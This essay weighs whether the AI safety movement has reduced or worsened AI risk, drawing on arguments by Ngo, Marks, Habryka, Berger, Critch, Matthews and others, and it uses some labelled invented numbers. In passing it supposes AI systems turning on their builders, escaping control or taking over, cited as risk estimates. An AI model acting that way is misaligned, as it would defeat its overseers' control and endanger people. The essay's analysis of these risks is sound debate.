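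Marks's main objection to the comparison is that an artillery shell never decides whom to attack. Better targeting only reduces the number of dead, but alignment research may help prevent the disaster itself if it makes the next AI system less likely to turn on the people who built it. Marks thinks safety work has already had some effect of this kind. Ngo doubts that anyone could tell. He says the labs have no solid signal of how close they are to losing control, so they could keep believing their plan was working until it failed.

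Marks first took Ngo to be asking him to stop working under the "AI safety" label, which recruiters can use to fill capabilities jobs. He found the argument sensible, but said he keeps his public writing to subjects he knows and avoids denouncing or promoting groups. Ngo said he mainly wanted to know whether people like Marks reach their conclusions by a kind of reasoning that is easy to corrupt, and that the label was a smaller issue.

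Marks checks himself by asking whether he would be glad for every AI company to have his results. If so, he probably isn't working just to help Anthropic win. He admitted that he has been publishing less and that this may be a bad sign. Some of the unpublished work is dull or tied up with Anthropic's private training methods, but some would also make models more valuable, and he would have to argue with colleagues to release it. Ngo replied that engineers who work on targeting would have the same trouble. Marks still leads his team at Anthropic, but he wrote that speeding up a favorite AI company is very unlikely to be the best option for somebody trying to improve the world. He thought it plausible that some safety researchers at the labs should leave for outside groups that test the companies' models.

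## Adding up the whole movement: Habryka, Berger and others on the net effect

Ngo refused to add up the good and the harm, but others have tried to do so for the whole movement rather than for one grant or technique. None of them has produced anything like a proper calculation. One reader of *What just happened?* hoped somebody would attempt one with numbers instead of "vibes". So far there are a few short verdicts, mostly in interviews and comments, and some better arguments about how to do the calculation.

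### Compared with what?

Two of Ngo's commenters, whom he calls Tom and Lukas, agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether the safety community had produced the opposite of its aim. Lukas said that making something worse naturally means making it worse than if you had done nothing. He thought that if everyone in AI safety were removed from history, people would understand less about alignment by the time AI reached its present ability, so by this test the community had succeeded.

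Tom agreed that the community had probably not left alignment worse off than if it had never existed. But he compared what its members did with what they could easily have done instead, such as refusing to work on capabilities or join the labs. He thought they had plausibly failed by that test, though he did not fully endorse the argument.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's understanding of alignment at today's level of AI deserves a score of 30.

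| Baseline | Score in that world | Net effect of what people did | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI safety movement | 10 | +20 | Whether the movement was worth having |
| The same movement, refusing capabilities work | 50 | −20 | Whether its members chose well |

Both results are correct, and someone who quotes only one of them will mislead people who have the other baseline in mind.

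Lukas objected that any group looks bad next to a version of itself that put everything into one goal. EA would have done more for farm animals if everyone working on the far future had worked on animals instead, but it would be odd to accuse EA of harming animals. Tom replied that moving from factory farming to pandemics looks innocent, whereas moving toward giving power to the good guys, "aka ourselves", looks more suspicious. That is a fair point about motives, but it doesn't change how the effects add up. Lukas accepted that Tom's comparison was reasonable and said only that "pessimizing" was a confusing word for it.

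He also thought the charge might fit Anthropic's founders better than the community at large. If they drew people away from safety research and into building models, it would be fair to count that loss against them even on his own baseline.

The table covers only alignment, and the 50 is the least reliable number in it. Another reader imagined a world in which everyone worried about AI had stayed away from capabilities work for the past 15 years. The reader thought Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would still have continued their work, but more slowly. No head of a lab would have said that AI might kill everyone, so campaigners would look like complete outsiders when they met a senator, and the labs would lobby against them. The reader also doubted that researchers would use the extra time well if they were afraid of discovering anything useful.

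This is a good reason to expect less from refusal than Tom does. But it assumes that people outside the labs could never have made concern about the danger respectable, and that politicians listen to chief executives' warnings rather than to the evidence of what AI can do. Although Marks defends much of the labs' safety work, he pointed out that people can observe the effects of what they did more easily than the effects of holding back, so retrospectives tend to be biased toward action.

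### Berger passes on a worry

In 2021 Yudkowsky was saying that OpenAI's launch outweighed everything else its founders had done. That July Alexander Berger, then joint chief executive of Open Philanthropy, raised a milder version of the worry in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. Berger said that Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science, thought one of the biggest effects of EA's concern about AI had been to bring DeepMind and OpenAI into existence and speed up the whole field.

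Berger offered Nielsen's argument as an example of how well-meant warnings could have turned out to be harmful, and said he hadn't seen the EA community grapple with it much. He didn't say that Nielsen was right, or that the result was clearly bad if he was. The subject was still awkward for him, because he was one of the two heads of the foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million, which was also the largest funder of the podcast he was speaking on. It was a little less awkward because he ran the half of the foundation that worked on global health.

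Elsewhere in the interview, Berger used an example from Carl Shulman to explain why he found the far future hard to plan for. If you had saved a neighbor's life 10,000 years ago, most of the effect might have come from speeding up human history by about a millionth of a year, so that perhaps a hundred more people are alive today. You couldn't have known that. The founding of the labs may be similar, with its main effect being an acceleration that nobody was aiming at. But the people who worried about AI had thought a great deal about acceleration, so they can't claim the same ignorance.

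He also described a check on Open Philanthropy's spending on criminal justice in the United States. If the prison population were still growing after five years, he would start to doubt the grants, even though nobody can see what would have happened without them. He thought that work on the far future mostly lacked such checks. A rough equivalent for AI is to ask whether the world looks as we would expect if a decade of safety work had succeeded. Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance of takeover within three years is surely not what the funders hoped for. That should raise doubts about the work, but it can't settle the matter, because the world might look worse without it.

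Later in 2021, the EA Forum writer who had extended Yudkowsky's verdict to everyone who popularized AI risk also quoted Berger and asked why readers weren't freaking out. A commenter who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 replied that people with inside experience and a negative impression felt constrained from speaking publicly and also had conflicts of interest. If that was common, the verdicts published in those years were probably more favorable to the labs than the private ones.

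### Critch's case for OpenAI

Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI and cofounded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave a much clearer verdict in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). He judged that OpenAI had reduced the risk of extinction on balance, mainly because its useful but flawed products had made public discussion of AI more concrete, a reason its defenders often give. He also thought OpenAI's testimony to Congress had helped, compared with both a more secretive OpenAI and no OpenAI at all.

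He thought people were vilifying OpenAI too much. It was easy to criticize because it had made its products and opinions public, and he feared that other companies would learn from the criticism to say less.

Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20%, and at less than 10% without a major international effort to regulate AI. These estimates largely explain his verdict. Suppose the chance of survival is 10% without such an effort and 60% with one (the 60% is invented for illustration). His overall estimate then implies a 20% chance that the effort happens, and raising that chance by ten percentage points adds five points to the chance of survival. On numbers like these, a product that gets politicians to take AI seriously can make up for a good deal of lost time.

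He also thought there was about a 50% chance that people would gradually lose control of an economy run by many AI systems, each obeying its owner, and then go extinct. He put the chance of a single AI getting out of control at 15% to 25%. Public debate and regulation are obvious remedies for the gradual disaster, which he thought more likely. Someone who mostly fears a single runaway AI, and doubts that governments can do anything about it, will value the debate less and mind the acceleration more.

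Critch's verdict is weak because it omits the investment that ChatGPT had attracted and treats Microsoft separately. He was so alarmed by Microsoft's "reckless deployment" that he wanted regulators to stop it from training large models, and he hoped somebody would buy OpenAI back from it. He declined to name the products he had in mind, but one was very probably Bing's chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. He credited OpenAI with waking people up and blamed Microsoft for recklessness, although the two companies were partners. He said that Microsoft's recent behavior had raised his estimate for the single runaway AI, which had been 10% to 15%. Part of that increase reflects what he had learned about how careless companies are, rather than new damage. But if even a few percentage points were damage, they should count in judging OpenAI's net effect.

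The verdict was also provisional, because Critch expected to learn over the next year or two whether he agreed with OpenAI's plans for superintelligence.

Critch's history suggests that some people would have worried about AI even without the movement. He says he became worried in 2010, when the machine learning professor Andrew Ng visited Berkeley and convinced him that people would build AGI in their lifetimes. Ng later famously compared fearing AI to fearing overpopulation on Mars. But Critch then found a job at MIRI, and without the movement he might have had nowhere to act on his worry.

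MacAskill, Soares, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours and the blogger Scott Alexander have all written at length about AI risk, but no comparable verdict on the whole movement has been found from any of them.

### Habryka's rule for counting

In March 2026, LessWrong users discussed capacity-building, the field's term for programs that recruit and train people to work on catastrophic risks. One commenter wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all, loosely speaking, results of such work. The commenter wasn't sure whether to count the labs, but said that anyone who did would probably have to conclude that capacity-building had been "strongly net negative to date".

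Habryka replied that this was pretty plausible but not obvious. He argued that if you count costs so broadly that all the labs belong to the movement, you have to count benefits just as broadly. The movement has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons and trying to do something about it. It is also one of the few places where people can look for ideas now that they need them. He thought these benefits possibly outweighed the harm done by the acceleration.

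His rule is sound, and people on both sides break it. One of Ngo's commenters accused those who defend speeding up AI of "accounting fraud", because they credit themselves with good that wouldn't have happened otherwise while assuming the harm would have happened anyway. Someone called this ungenerous and said that even a lab that refused to race commercially would have to keep up with the most capable models to have any effect on safety. That may be true, but it only explains why the lab would accept the harm of speeding up AI, and that harm still has to be counted.

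People who follow the rule can still reach different answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the labs have done 100 units of harm and the rest of the movement has done 60 units of good, but that only a quarter of the harm and half of the good would not have happened without the movement. Counting everything the movement contributed to gives 60 − 100, or −40, while counting only those portions gives 30 − 25, or +5. Both methods treat good and harm consistently, but it would be fraudulent to count all 60 units of good and only 25 of harm, for a total of +35.

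The fractions are also debatable. The fraction for the good should be smaller if companies would have fixed the most visible problems anyway, as a commenter told Marks.

The post that prompted the March discussion expressed more confidence than Habryka that the net effect was positive. Its writer's intuition was that the world would be worse off without the movement, and that the movement hadn't sped up AI enough to deprive society of much useful time. Without it, the writer thought, people would be facing the same risks "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". The writer was counting only the time in which people know what they are preparing for, much as Christiano did when he defended RLHF, so there could be less of it even if AI progressed more slowly.

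Whether that holds depends heavily on how much time is at stake. Christiano's few days are negligible, and so, for most purposes, are the 8 to 16 weeks that Habryka attributed to ChatGPT. But one of Ngo's readers allowed for as much as four years, which is long enough even for slow preparations such as training researchers and passing laws, and at least some people would very likely have used the time.

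The author also argued that a new training program can hardly speed up AI now, because so many people with no interest in catastrophic risk are already putting money and effort into it. The program can still noticeably increase the small number of people working on safety. This is a good reason to keep running such programs, but it doesn't improve the record of the earlier ones.

### Some of it very good, some of it very bad

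Habryka doesn't put much weight on the total. In the same exchange he said that the biggest problem with most capacity-building is that it undermines what other capacity-building has achieved. He thinks some capacity-building is predictably extremely good for the world and some is predictably extremely bad. If he is right, a donor could learn almost nothing about what to fund from an average near zero.

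When asked how to tell which was which, Habryka said he had no one-sentence test, but the best short version was to look at the incentives people will face after a program. Some programs mostly send people to places that reward them for building stronger AI or becoming more powerful themselves. Others put people where their main incentive is to help everyone else understand what is going on, with some regard for accuracy. He accepted that both groups would have exceptions, and offered to register predictions about the groups as a whole.

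This fits what he has said elsewhere. He has never played down the acceleration, and in 2023 he argued, against Christiano, that RLHF had helped cause much of it. He also says he is much more likely to invite Garrabrant to his private retreats than to invite former lab employees. So he already applies the test to people, and anyone who accepts the test will think the movement's worst mistake was sending its recruits to the labs.

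The test is convenient for Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a site meant to help people understand things. But LessWrong's record is more mixed than the test suggests. According to Ngo, DeepMind's cofounder Shane Legg was an early LessWrong user. Habryka allows for exceptions, but Legg is a major one. As Yudkowsky found, helping people see what is coming can lead some of them to build it.

### Being right about AI

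In the spring of 2026, the former journalist Matthews set off another round of the argument by apologizing in *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026). At an EA conference in 2015, he had found that most people wanted to talk about AI. He wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could do enormous good for poor people and animals. He now finds it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong, and he trusts the people who saw AI coming much more than he did then.

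Matthews works for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), as he mentions in the essay. He apologizes only for not being open to the idea that AI would be hugely important, and doesn't ask whether the people who believed it made things better. He gives three examples of people he met in 2015 whose bet on AI proved right, and two of them, Chris Olah and Amanda Askell, became prominent at Anthropic. Someone could agree with him about their foresight and still think Anthropic made the race worse.

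The movement may have predicted AI's progress well partly because it helped speed that progress up. Matthews is impressed that Aschenbrenner predicted $520 billion of spending on AI infrastructure for 2026, when actual spending was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion. But Aschenbrenner's own fund invests in chip production, and a prediction that AI will arrive soon is more likely to come true if the people making it are helping to build AI. The predictions are still some evidence of good judgment, since plenty of people have tried to build things and failed, but they are a little less impressive for this reason.

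In a reply titled *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj wrote that some virologists were right that viruses could be extremely dangerous, and then did laboratory research that may have started the COVID-19 pandemic. He thinks EA did something similar. In his view, people who believed in powerful AI discovered scaling laws, which skeptics like Matthews in 2015 would never have bothered to look for. That discovery made it much less risky for investors to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model.

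Henryaj compares the AI safety community with Leo Szilard, the physicist who realized that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard kept quiet about it for years and urged colleagues to do the same. He pressed the American government to build a bomb only once he believed that Germany was working on one. Henryaj thinks the AI safety community didn't go through a similar period of silence, at a time when it wasn't obvious that anybody else wanted to spend millions on language models.

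He admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The comparison with Szilard is weaker than it looks, because Szilard was hiding a specific idea that few people had, while bigger computers were available to anyone and Google had both the money and the researchers to try them. Silence might have delayed large language models by a few years, about as much as Ngo's readers were willing to grant. Even henryaj doesn't think the past settles what to do now. Since the race has started, he thinks it is probably better for the United States to lead it than China, and better still for governments to agree to slow down.

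### Did the movement change much at all?

Matthews also posted the essay on the EA Forum, on April 15, 2026, where the most persistent critic made nearly the opposite complaint, suspecting that AI would have developed in much the same way without the safety movement. The critic said that *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had already made everyone afraid of intelligent machines, and that companies would have studied how their models work anyway, because customers don't want a product that nobody understands. Australia might also have planned its AI safety institute regardless, the critic said, since the government's announcements seemed mostly about fake pornography and jobs.

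If that is right, the net effect is close to zero. The commenter therefore concluded that EA should have stuck to providing malaria nets and getting hens out of cages. This compares what happened with another baseline, in which the same people spend the same money on their older causes. Someone answered that a farmer's promise to free hens from their cages is worth nothing if everyone dies before the farmer keeps it. Someone else said that malaria nets last only three years, so they would still do their work if the world ended soon after. But the usual estimates of what a net achieves assume that the children it saves, most of them under five, will live full lives and earn more for 40 years. The critic replied that the future would probably fall somewhere between extinction and paradise, in which case helping people now still matters a great deal.

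One participant, who had once thought AI was a "nothingburger", distinguished forecasting the risk from reducing it more clearly than Matthews had. This person now gave the safety community credit for its forecasts, but called whether it had done much about the risk "a different debate", and thought Matthews would be right even if it had done nothing. Another participant thought the critic had missed a stronger argument, that early safety work may have made the race start sooner and run faster, so the whole effort could have done more harm than good. This participant hadn't studied the history enough to say whether it had.

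The movement's defenders listed what it had built, including government safety institutes, independent testers such as METR, and training programs. One of them conceded that for every item it was hard to say who deserved the credit and whether the effect was good, but thought the overall effect was clearly good. A reader objected that these were all steps toward reducing risk, while the critic had asked whether they reduced it. The defender agreed, and said that AI hadn't yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That is a reasonable excuse, but it means the list is only weak evidence of reduced risk until something has gone wrong or nearly has.

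Another commenter argued that the movement's concern about AI may end up funding charitable work such as distributing malaria nets. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which the commenter put at about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Open Philanthropy had given away in its history. By Habryka's rule, anyone who credits the movement with this money must also hold it responsible for whatever Anthropic has done to speed up the AI race.

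The pledge matters most to someone who uses Tom's stricter baseline, which compares the actual movement with one that had refused to work on capabilities. That movement would still have had its ideas, its training programs and probably its independent testers, so these mostly don't affect the comparison. It would not have had Anthropic's fortune or as many friends inside the labs. A defender who accepts this baseline therefore has to argue that the money and the influence were worth the acceleration, and most of the money has yet to be spent.
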